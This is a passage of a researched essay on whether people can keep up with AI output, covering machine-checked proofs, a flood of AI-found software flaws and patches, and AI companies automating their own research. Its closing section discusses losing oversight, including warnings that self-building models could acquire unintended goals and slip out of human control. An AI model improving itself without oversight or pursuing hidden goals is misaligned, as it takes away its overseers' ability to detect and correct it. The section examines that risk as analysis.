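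That work has started. On 1 December, eleven days after the release, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Quanta Magazine reports that about half of new mathematics papers now disclose some use of AI. Hexagon, a new preprint server, asks contributors how much of their own submission they understand.

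### Building on proofs that nobody has read

A later proof can use a checked theorem without anyone understanding how it was proved, because the proof needs only the theorem's statement. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how researchers can reuse anything that enters Lean's library, which makes Lean faster to work with as more people contribute. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presents a checked version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry, whose theorems both people and AI agents can import into new proofs.

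Within a single project, AI systems already build on their own work that no human has read. Claude proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in the Fermat proof, and presumably no human read most of them before Claude used them to prove the next ones. The classification of finite simple groups is close to an example across two projects, because its final statement depends on Tau Ceti, the AI-written library whose definitions worried Buzzard. The file containing that statement uses more than 250,000 lines of the library.

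But both cases follow mathematics that people had already worked out. A clearer example would be an AI proof that depends on a new theorem whose proof only a machine has followed. The Riemann proof is not an example, since it depends directly only on Mathlib, but there is no technical obstacle to the next proof depending on its result. Such research would be close to Good's route to a singularity, with each machine result leading to another without a person reading them in between.

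People have also built on proofs they had not read. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the classification of finite simple groups was complete, and mathematicians used it widely, though hardly any of them could have followed the whole argument. The proof had a serious gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith did not close until 2004, with a proof of more than 1,000 pages. Until then, other results relied on a theorem without a complete proof. In this respect, a computer-checked theorem is safer to build on than the classification was during those two decades.

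The pace may still be a problem. Jared Lichtman, who launched a project in September to translate all known mathematics into formal code, has asked people to imagine the next trillion lines, about 59,000 times the length of the Riemann proof. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about AI and sympathetic to the goal, but they warn that a badly run rush to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage. Such damage could come from a subtly wrong definition in a shared library, because every later proof that imports it may pass every check and still be about the wrong thing.

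## Software flaws found faster than they can be fixed

A report of a security flaw (a mistake in a program that an attacker could use to break in) protects nobody until someone repairs the program and the people who run it install the repair. AI systems have become very good at finding flaws, but people still do most of the work after a flaw is found. In one academic test cited in Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), language models found under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

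### From a report to an installed repair

| Step | Who does it | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A researcher, a company or an AI system | Find the flaw and report it privately |
| Confirmation | The program's maintainers | Decide whether the flaw is real, whether attackers could use it, and how serious it is |
| Repair | Usually the maintainers | Write a change, called a patch, and test it |
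| Release | Maintainers and packagers | Publish a new version and prepare it for each operating system |
| Installation | Whoever runs the software | Find out whether they are affected, then update |

Curl is an open-source program for transferring data, with billions of installations. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), by its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes how the project handled reports of possible security flaws before the recent flood of them. A security team of seven experienced maintainers received three or four reports a week, and a maintainer replied within an hour on average. Assessing a report took anything from hours to several days and usually involved several maintainers. Only a small fraction of reports turned out to be real security flaws.

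If a team receives 100 reports of software flaws each week and can handle 20, the queue grows by 80 a week. After ten weeks, 800 reports are waiting, and one that arrives then will wait 40 weeks for its turn. If the team doubles in size, the queue still grows by 60 a week.

If each report takes an hour to check, the team spends 20 hours for every real flaw it identifies when 5% of reports are valid, and two hours when 50% are.

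Improving the quality of reports does not solve the problem of their volume. With 20 hours a week, the team identifies one real flaw a week at the lower quality and ten at the higher. But in both cases 800 reports are still unreviewed after ten weeks, and these contain about 40 real flaws at the lower quality and 400 at the higher.

### Curl's two floods

Curl has had both problems within a year. The project began paying rewards for security flaws in April 2019, and by 2025 people were using AI to write false reports in the hope of being paid. One report that Stenberg has shown to audiences described a function that did not exist and a crash that never happened. According to LWN, a news site for open-source developers, he asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He also banned offenders, but they could open new accounts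 the next day. In January 2026 the project received seven submissions within 16 hours (ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*), and it ended the rewards on the 31st, as Stenberg had announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026).

The false reports had almost stopped by spring, probably partly because AI models had improved. But accurate reports then began to arrive in much larger numbers. In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that curl had received hundreds of reports in a few months, all made with the help of AI. He found them typically correct but much too long. In his weekly letter of 24 October 2026, he counted about ten new reports a day during a bad week, roughly twenty times the rate a year earlier.

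His slides for a talk that month, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), add that better reports take longer to assess, presumably because nobody can dismiss them at a glance. They also cite an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take an engineer 1,780 hours and cost about $128,000, before any repairs. Such a scanner fails Simon's condition because it gives people far more to read than it saves them from reading.

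Curl's maintainers responded by handling low- and medium-severity reports in public so that outsiders could help. They also limited each contributor to two open change proposals, much as arXiv limited authors to three active submissions.

### The national database

When a software flaw becomes public, it normally receives a CVE number, which identifies it in a shared international list. Analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database then add details such as a severity score and the products affected, which help organisations decide what to repair first. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the database, used to aim to add these details to every entry, but announced in April 2026 that it no longer would (NIST, 2026).

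NIST's analysts completed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. But submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and were almost a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. NIST now prioritizes the flaws with the greatest potential for widespread harm, and it moved the backlog from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". NIST concedes that its filtering criteria may miss some serious flaws. Users can request an analysis by email, but they first have to notice that a neglected entry matters to them.

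*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from the security company VulnCheck, counts 93,450 CVEs published in 2026 by early November. At last year's record pace, NIST's analysts would have finished analyzing fewer than four in ten of them. The backlog dates from early 2024, when language models were still poor at finding flaws, so AI did not start it.

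### How many flaws get repaired

The best public figures on flaws that AI has found come from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 to let selected companies and open-source projects use its Mythos model for security work. Anthropic publishes a count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, and these are its figures for 2 November, from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) and Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*.

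| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Findings that outside experts had reviewed | 6,376 |
| Findings that they judged valid | 6,009 |
| Findings that Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers had repaired | 629 |

Maintainers had repaired about 12% of the flaws reported to them. VulnCheck gives a lower figure of 217 repairs, but Cornelißen points out that this leaves out repairs that maintainers published without updating Anthropic on the report's status.

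The review queue is growing faster than the one in the calculation above. Over roughly the two months before 2 November, the models added 11,813 findings and the reviewers checked 1,368, or nearly nine new findings for each one reviewed. At that pace, the reviewers would need more than four years to clear the findings already waiting. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". It has since offered to send projects unreviewed findings, which shifts the reviewing from Anthropic's experts to the maintainers.

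The 12% may understate the share of flaws that people eventually repair. Anthropic's public list of individual findings more than doubled in those two months, so many maintainers had probably received their reports only recently. The count also omits flaws that companies find and repair in their own products. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) suggests that this number can be large. Inside one company, the people who learn of a flaw can also order the repair, as coastal officials can order an evacuation. However, the internal figure is hard to compare with the 629 without knowing how serious those issues were or how many remain.

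Carefully checking findings before reporting them seems to help too. Cornelißen runs a small project that also searches open-source software with AI, and it verifies every finding first. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported. Such a small project can choose its targets, and checking limits how many flaws it can report, but its result is consistent with the second calculation, in which maintainers get more done when they spend fewer hours on false alarms.

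### The PHP emergency

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by websites worldwide, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Either flaw could let an attacker take control of a server under some conditions. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives an unusually frank history of the flaws.

A developer had noticed the first signs of the more serious flaw in 2024, while repairing something else. At the time, nobody could show a practical attack, and other problems looked more urgent. The security team worked out several possible repairs, but each had a drawback. Some would have broken existing programs, some could have given attackers new ways to crash servers, and some required changes to many extensions maintained by others. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a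 repair, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames both the team's decision process and its shortage of people.

On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. The repair took ten weeks, even though it became the foundation's top security priority and people eventually worked on it around the clock.

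The case supports the weaker premise that new information brings some improvement, because proof of an attack led people to make a decision they had postponed. It counts against P2 because the team had known about the underlying problem for about two years. In Karl Deutsch's terms, they had noticed it but had not managed to interpret it fully or choose a response. More reports would not necessarily have helped them choose. Between July and mid-October the team published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

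The last steps depended on very few people. The flaws' identifying numbers leaked on 20 October, two days before the planned release, and the team brought the release forward. A volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared installable packages, according to EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). Website operators then spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new version and how to check that it had installed (InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026)). In November PHP released fixes for seven more critical flaws, one of which resulted from an incomplete October fix, as Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*.

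### When attackers act first

Information about a security flaw can do harm before the flaw is fixed, because attackers can use it too. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the PHP flaws four days before the repairs came out. Other information that nobody uses is normally just wasted. An unread paper does no harm beyond the effort of writing it, and the shopkeeper can't make a storm worse by learning about it.

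Keeping a flaw secret gives less protection than it used to, because other people with similar AI models are likely to find it. Calif and OpenAI reported the same flaw on the same day, and VulnCheck found that duplicates on Anthropic's list rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months. Anthropic has responded by giving maintainers less time before it discloses a flaw. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, dates the change to 2027. The PHP repair took 71 days from the first report of a working attack, so it would have missed the 30-day deadline by almost six weeks.

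Publishing a repair also reveals the flaw, since anyone can compare the old code with the new. Google has reported that attackers now use AI to find flaws this way, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026).

Suppose 1,000 servers have a flaw that few attackers know about, and attackers break into 1% of them each week. The maintainers publish a repair, and 90% of operators install it immediately. Attackers study the repair and begin breaking into 20% of the remaining 100 servers each week, so there are now 20 break-ins a week instead of 10. Break-ins fall in the first week only if more than 95% of operators install the repair. Publishing it is still worthwhile, because the number of unrepaired servers should keep falling and attackers might have found the flaw anyway, but the benefit depends heavily on how quickly the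 slowest operators install it.

So far there is little sign of a catastrophe. VulnCheck has linked 442 CVEs to Anthropic's discoveries and knows of only two that attackers have exploited. VulnCheck takes this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated, but it sells its own vulnerability data, and attackers may not have reached the rest yet.

### Hurried repairs and the November outages

Operators who know this have good reason to rush repairs, which can break things. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the hotel company Marriott. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours. An internal network that the National Security Agency uses for classified communication also went down on 17 November.

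Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed that last outage on patching. He told Fox News that some systems, including the NSA's, had "not come back up" as expected after the PHP alert. The agency mentioned only scheduled routine maintenance, which could refer to the same work.

The evidence about the other outages is much weaker. The government said it had no indication that they were connected or that attackers had caused them. Microsoft said AI did not cause its failure, which it traced partly to a hidden defect in a network repair it began installing in the summer, months before the PHP alert. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug. *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026) describes an anonymously sourced *Washington Sun* report claiming that bank executives had privately told members of Congress that repairs for AI-found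 flaws were responsible. The banks have not publicly confirmed this.

Even one such case shows that operators may shut down their own systems if they install a repair untested, and that testing it for a week gives attackers a week to break in. Clayton expects more outages as organisations upgrade ageing equipment (Slashdot's *US Intelligence Chief Predicts More Tech Outages As Systems Undergo Upgrades* (2026)).

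### Can AI do the repairs as well?

AI could also confirm flaws, repair them and test the repairs, which would let these steps keep up with discovery. The PHP team already uses AI to check reports and group those with the same cause. Stenberg says AI-assisted reports often include a good demonstration of the problem, which used to be hard work for the reporter. He finds that AI, like human reporters, is still bad at telling an ordinary bug from a security flaw.

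The clearest measurements of automated repair come from the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Seven teams' systems worked without human help on real open-source programs containing planted flaws. They found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, taking about 45 minutes on average. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11. Today's models are considerably stronger than those used in the contest.

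Results from a working project are less clear-cut. On 5 November 2026, Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 reports of security flaws in one email, many with suggested patches. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg 2026) describes how the maintainers judged them.

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Real security flaw, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

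A few of the patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to analyse the report and write the repair. Stenberg doesn't say how many fell into each group. After 13 days the maintainers had dealt with about 30 of the 41 real problems. A maintainer who approved every suggestion automatically would have added a security flaw to curl, because in the report that was completely wrong, the AI recommended replacing correct code with a version that contained the flaw it warned about.

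Amdahl's law also limits how much time curl's maintainers could save by repairing flaws faster, since Stenberg says a repair is usually quick once they have confirmed the flaw.

Maintainers could delegate the approval as well, a choice that AI companies also face with code their own models write. Testing can show that a patch stops an attack and that the program still passes its existing tests. But no test could settle the PHP team's harder decision about whose programs to break and whose servers to put at risk. An AI system might well have recommended a good compromise in 2024, though the team would still have had to accept it. The foundation says that a person still makes every decision and works on every patch.

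Maintainers have little control over whether their fixes get installed. Phones and web browsers often update themselves, but banks and government agencies have more to lose from a bad update and often run old systems that weren't designed for constant change. Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, expects businesses to struggle to upgrade such systems as AI keeps finding serious flaws.

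The rate of new findings may also fall by itself. Most of the flaws AI is finding were already there, and Stenberg notes that new findings tend to be less serious. He thinks they will probably slow down eventually. A program that never changed would contain a limited number of flaws, so the benefit of finding them would be limited too, like the value of the shopkeeper's forecast. But curl does change, and in October Stenberg reported a steep rise in proposed changes written with AI, some by people who he suspects do not understand them. Any of those changes could introduce a new flaw.

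## AI companies automating their own research

AI now writes most of the code at AI companies, including code for building the next generation of AI. These companies are the most direct test of Good's argument, because an intelligence explosion requires AI research to keep speeding up even if people cannot read everything the machines produce.

### What people still do

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can work out how to solve a loosely described engineering problem, and that it can run a well-specified experiment at least as well as a skilled person. People's main remaining roles are choosing the questions, reviewing code, interpreting results, dividing up the computing power and approving the release of new models.

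In one Anthropic experiment, researchers and AI agents worked on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the starting result and the best one they could hope for. AI agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents designed all their own experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

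Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement about what to do next in a research project. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and had a separate copy of Claude compare the researcher's next step with a model's suggestion. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and the best model of April 2026 won 64%. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

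Customers divide the work in a similar way. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) examined about 400,000 coding sessions and found that people typically make most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most of those about how to do it. Choosing among ideas has also become a bigger job at Anthropic, where employees working with Claude now come up with far more than the company can pursue.

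### The human ceiling

The speed of research depends on how much of it people still have to do. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works out the limit with a model in which research consists of many tasks, all of them necessary. AI can do a share α of the tasks, and only people can do the rest. L is the amount of human labour, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is below one. With unlimited computing power,

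maximum research capacity = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)).

Suppose ten researchers each do one of ten equally large tasks, and σ is 0.5. Research capacity is then the harmonic mean of the amounts of work done on the tasks, which is 1 divided by the average of their reciprocals. At the start, each task gets one unit of work, so capacity is 1. If AI then does unlimited work on nine of the tasks, the reciprocals for those nine fall to zero. All ten researchers move to the last task, which now gets ten units of work, so its reciprocal is 1/10. The average over the ten tasks is 1/100, so capacity has risen to 100.

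The table shows the ceiling as a multiple of what the same people could do without AI. Tadepalli's main estimates use a σ of 0.61.

| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | about 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | about 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | about 130,000 |

The column for σ = 0 is Amdahl's law, in which plenty of one thing cannot make up for a shortage of another. In the other columns it partly can, so a company might, for example, run a thousand cheap experiments instead of thinking hard about which ten to run. Every column has a ceiling, but it rises without limit as automation nears completion.

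Which column applies probably depends on the task. Running more experiments may replace some careful thought, but writing more code cannot replace checking it. If people must approve a fixed share of what the machines produce, approval belongs in the first column, where automating 90% of the work makes research at most ten times faster.

Real computing power is limited too, so research capacity stays below the maximum. If σ is 0.5 and 90% of tasks are automated, a company whose AI supplied 99 times as much labour as its researchers would reach 55 times its original capacity, just over half the maximum.

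### Two conditions for an explosion

Tadepalli asks when AI progress would keep accelerating with no additional researchers or computing power. New ideas get harder to find, so each round of progress has to make possible the larger amount of research that the next round needs. In the model, progress keeps accelerating only if two quantities more than double whenever the total research done so far doubles. One is efficiency, the amount of research work AI can do with a given amount of computing power. The other is the human ceiling, which rises as AI learns to do more of the tasks.

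Tadepalli estimates from recent data that each doubling of research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient and raises the ceiling about 11-fold. Both conditions hold on these estimates, though the efficiency condition holds only narrowly. Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain inputs.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so progress keeps accelerating | 49% |
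| Only efficiency is too slow | 37% |
| Only the human ceiling rises too slowly | 7% |
| Both are too slow | 7% |

Tadepalli points out that the ranges of the inputs only reflect what researchers have published so far, so the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten.

The low figures for the human ceiling count against the view that people will inevitably hold research back, but they depend on an optimistic estimate of automation. Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers α from how long a task AI can complete. For AI systems since 2023, that length has doubled about every 131 days, and Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. At that rate, a company whose AI could do half its research tasks today would have automated 96%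 of them in a year. The calculation relies on 96 test tasks, mostly in software, where success is easier to define than in choosing a research direction.

The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which could hold research back even if machines did all the thinking. Research in the model is never fully automated, so it cannot show what would happen if people stopped taking part.

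### What the companies report

Anthropic publishes more of these figures than its rivals do. The table's figures for September and the third quarter come from a securities filing in October 2026.

| Company and period | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Over 80% | Merged code that Claude wrote |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Over 90% | Code contributions that Claude wrote |
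| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | Over 45 times | Code contributed per engineer per day, compared with 2024 |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 26% | AI research and development work that Claude led under human supervision |
| Google DeepMind, October 2026 | About 88% | Code changes that a person still had to steer or contribute to |

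None of these figures measures α. If researchers spend 40% of their time writing code and AI takes over 90% of that, AI does 36% of the work. With σ at 0.5, the limit set by the remaining human work is only about 2.4 times the original capacity.

The 26% figure comes closest to measuring α. Tadepalli describes how Anthropic sorted its research and development into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and had its own models rate how far AI had automated it. Anthropic estimates that the share Claude led was under 1% in February. Outsiders cannot check the ratings because the company published only the totals. The figure also counts work that Claude led under supervision, whereas Tadepalli defines α by what AI can do alone.

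Lines of code are an even less direct measure. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. But Kwa (2026), a researcher at the nonprofit evaluator METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions the increase implies that AI coding tools have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. The estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

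If engineers used to spend half their time coding, and every line still needs as much other work as before, even instant coding could only double their code output, as noted in the discussion of Kwa's post. An eightfold increase therefore means that engineers spend less time on the other work for each line, or that many of the lines matter less. As an example of code mattering less, one participant said that AI lets people try out more product ideas, but they find good ones about as often as before.

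In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a fourfold gain across everything employees do would be as useful as giving each of them four hours for every hour they work now, including in meetings. Redwood Research considers a gain that large very unlikely.

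In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and the company attributed one new model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. Both statements could be true if that help had only just begun to matter, though a company may also describe its progress differently in a technical report than in an interview.

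### Has research actually become faster?

Outsiders have made one detailed attempt to measure the speed-up at an AI company. METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on an index combining many tests, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

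*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to create a model, does not explain the current acceleration. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

If METR is right, research has sped up considerably while people still choose the questions. But a doubling is far less than 8 or 45 times, as one would expect if coding was only part of the work or much of the new code added little.

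The blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's models may instead have started improving faster because the company adopted a kind of training that OpenAI was already using. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started training them to reason at length. Nobody credited that jump to AI assistance, since coding agents were still poor. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount about a year later. If the same kind of training was the cause, AI assistance would explain much less of the acceleration, at least at its start. METR agrees that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

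The acceleration is also uneven. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found acceleration on three of four measures, and those three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. In November it gave six models, including the leading ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, according to its *Our latest work*.

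OpenAI's evidence is about pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before it is trained to be an assistant. OpenAI published the loss for 13 of its models, measured on OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

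Human work could explain this change, even though it looks like the beginning of an explosion. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of ordinary research all at once. An executive had given much the same account of the model released around the time of the change. If gw is right, the faster decline should end once OpenAI has caught up.

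Loss is also an incomplete measure of what a finished model can do. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, mostly because of later training (Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026)). The broader capability indexes do not show the sudden change found in the loss data. METR suggests that this gap exists because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, but Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) notes that this is only a hypothesis.

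### Is code review the slow step?

Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck. Suppose an engineer spent an hour a day in 2024 reading colleagues' code. At the same speed, reading all of it would take eight hours a day if each engineer produced eight times as much code, and 45 hours if each produced 45 times as much. Anthropic's engineers must therefore be reading much faster, reading much less of each change, or leaving most of the reading to machines.

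An automated reviewer at Anthropic now examines every proposed code change before anyone can merge it. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the claude.ai website. Anthropic's engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer adds something, though it would still have missed the other two thirds.

Studies outside the AI companies suggest the problem is more general. In 2025 Faros AI, a company that sells software for tracking engineers' work, analysed data from more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes, but their reviews took 91% longer. This was a comparison, not an experiment, and a queue for review does not prove that every review was necessary.

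To test whether automatic tests could replace reviewers, METR asked the maintainers of software projects whether they would accept changes that AI agents had written and that had passed a standard set of tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half, according to METR's *Notes*. A company that merged every change that passed would save reviewers' time, but its code would accumulate changes that experienced reviewers would have rejected.

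The time people spend checking AI's work can cancel out the time it saves them. In an experiment in early 2025, METR found that 16 experienced developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, partly because they had to check and correct what it wrote. Today's models are much better, but METR has had trouble repeating the measurement. Between 30% and 50% of the developers in a later study said they left some tasks out of it because they did not want to do them without AI, so METR (2026) thinks its newer estimates probably understate the benefit.

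### Bottlenecks or full automation

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that machine intelligence will grow explosively. One is bottlenecks, and another is that good ideas become harder to find. For every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad concludes that anyone who predicts sustained explosive growth needs unusually strong evidence that AI will be an exception.

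The formula for the human ceiling supports Thorstad's argument as long as people keep a substantial share of the work. At 50% automation, even unlimited computing power would speed up research by at most about sixfold in any column of the table. But by the same formula, the argument weakens quickly as people's share shrinks. A critic who relies on human bottlenecks has to explain why people will keep doing the last few tasks, or why research will slow down for some other reason.

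Anthropic doubts that the remaining tasks will prevent rapid change. It argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well, and that brilliant new ideas come years apart. Even if Claude never learns to choose good research questions, each researcher could direct far more work than before. Anthropic also suspects that models will acquire good research judgement, as they have acquired other skills they once lacked.

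That may happen, but there is still little evidence for it, since Claude made worse choices than people in the cases where people had chosen well. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life" (Globaia).

Forecasts differ by more than a decade. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away, but that bottlenecks could appear. A simple model by Kwa, which METR published in February 2026, predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032. In a debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast on 27 November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any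 human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

Part of the disagreement is about whether progress would keep accelerating at a company that automated its research. Erdil and colleagues had earlier estimated that each doubling of research effort in computer chess produced about 0.83 doublings of efficiency, too few to sustain that acceleration. Tadepalli lists this central estimate beside his own. Another group's estimate for language models was 1.89. Chess programs had decades of research behind them, so the easiest improvements may already have been made. Language models are newer, but they will eventually run out of easy improvements too.

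Experiments could also slow down fully automated research, as Kelly argued. Most of an AI company's experiments run on computers, so it does not have to wait for patients to recover as medical researchers do, but it does have to wait for large training runs to finish, and it has a limited number of chips. Researchers disagree about whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. If it cannot, a company that replaced its human researchers with AI could still improve its models only as fast as it could obtain computing power.

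It may be hard to tell in advance who is right. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that existing evidence is not enough to forecast automated research, and that people may be unable to detect or rule out an intelligence explosion before it happens.

### What people give up when they stop reading

In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error at Anthropic a thousandfold. The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that a person would have needed four years to do it. Understanding each fix as well as its author did would have taken a person much of that time. Delegation was worthwhile because the engineer could see that the errors had fallen. This supports Good's route to faster progress, in which people benefit from results they have not examined, but it does not show that people can absorb more information.

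People who delegate this much lose track of how their systems work, which matters most when something goes wrong. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." The company can ask Claude to investigate, and Claude often succeeds. Claude once traced a fault that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs in about two hours; a person would have needed two or three days. But employees then depend on Claude's explanation as well as its code.

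They also lose an independent check. When one copy of Claude writes code, another reviews it and a third judges whether the session succeeded, all three may overlook the same mistake. Mathematicians reduce this risk by running several separately written checkers on an important proof. Using another company's model as the reviewer would help, though models trained on similar data may share weaknesses.

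Employees also lose some contact with one another. Another member of Anthropic's staff said that colleagues used to do each other small favours, such as helping to get a script running, and that asking Claude is faster but replaces a chance to work with somebody. People also learn what their colleagues are doing through such conversations, so a company that loses them may need more formal ways to keep track of its research.

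People outside Anthropic have even less to read. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document, unlike the public one, called it plausible that the company had passed that level, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators.

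The most serious loss would be the ability to notice that a model has acquired goals its makers did not intend. Anthropic warns that if models build their successors, today's rare cases of such behaviour could become more frequent and harder to understand, until people lose control. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says the company must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. AI companies have no program that can check a new model's goals as Lean checks a proof, and Anthropic says it may be impossible to build the tools people would need to tell whether AI self-improvement was going well.

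## Two forecasts of how fast society can absorb powerful AI

Even if AI companies automate all of their research, hospitals, firms and governments will still have to put the results to use. Two widely read essays disagree mainly about how long that will take. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs Anthropic, expects powerful AI to bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress within five to ten years. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over several decades. They also doubt that AI will surpass people by as much as Amodei thinks, but they say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

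### A century of biology in ten years

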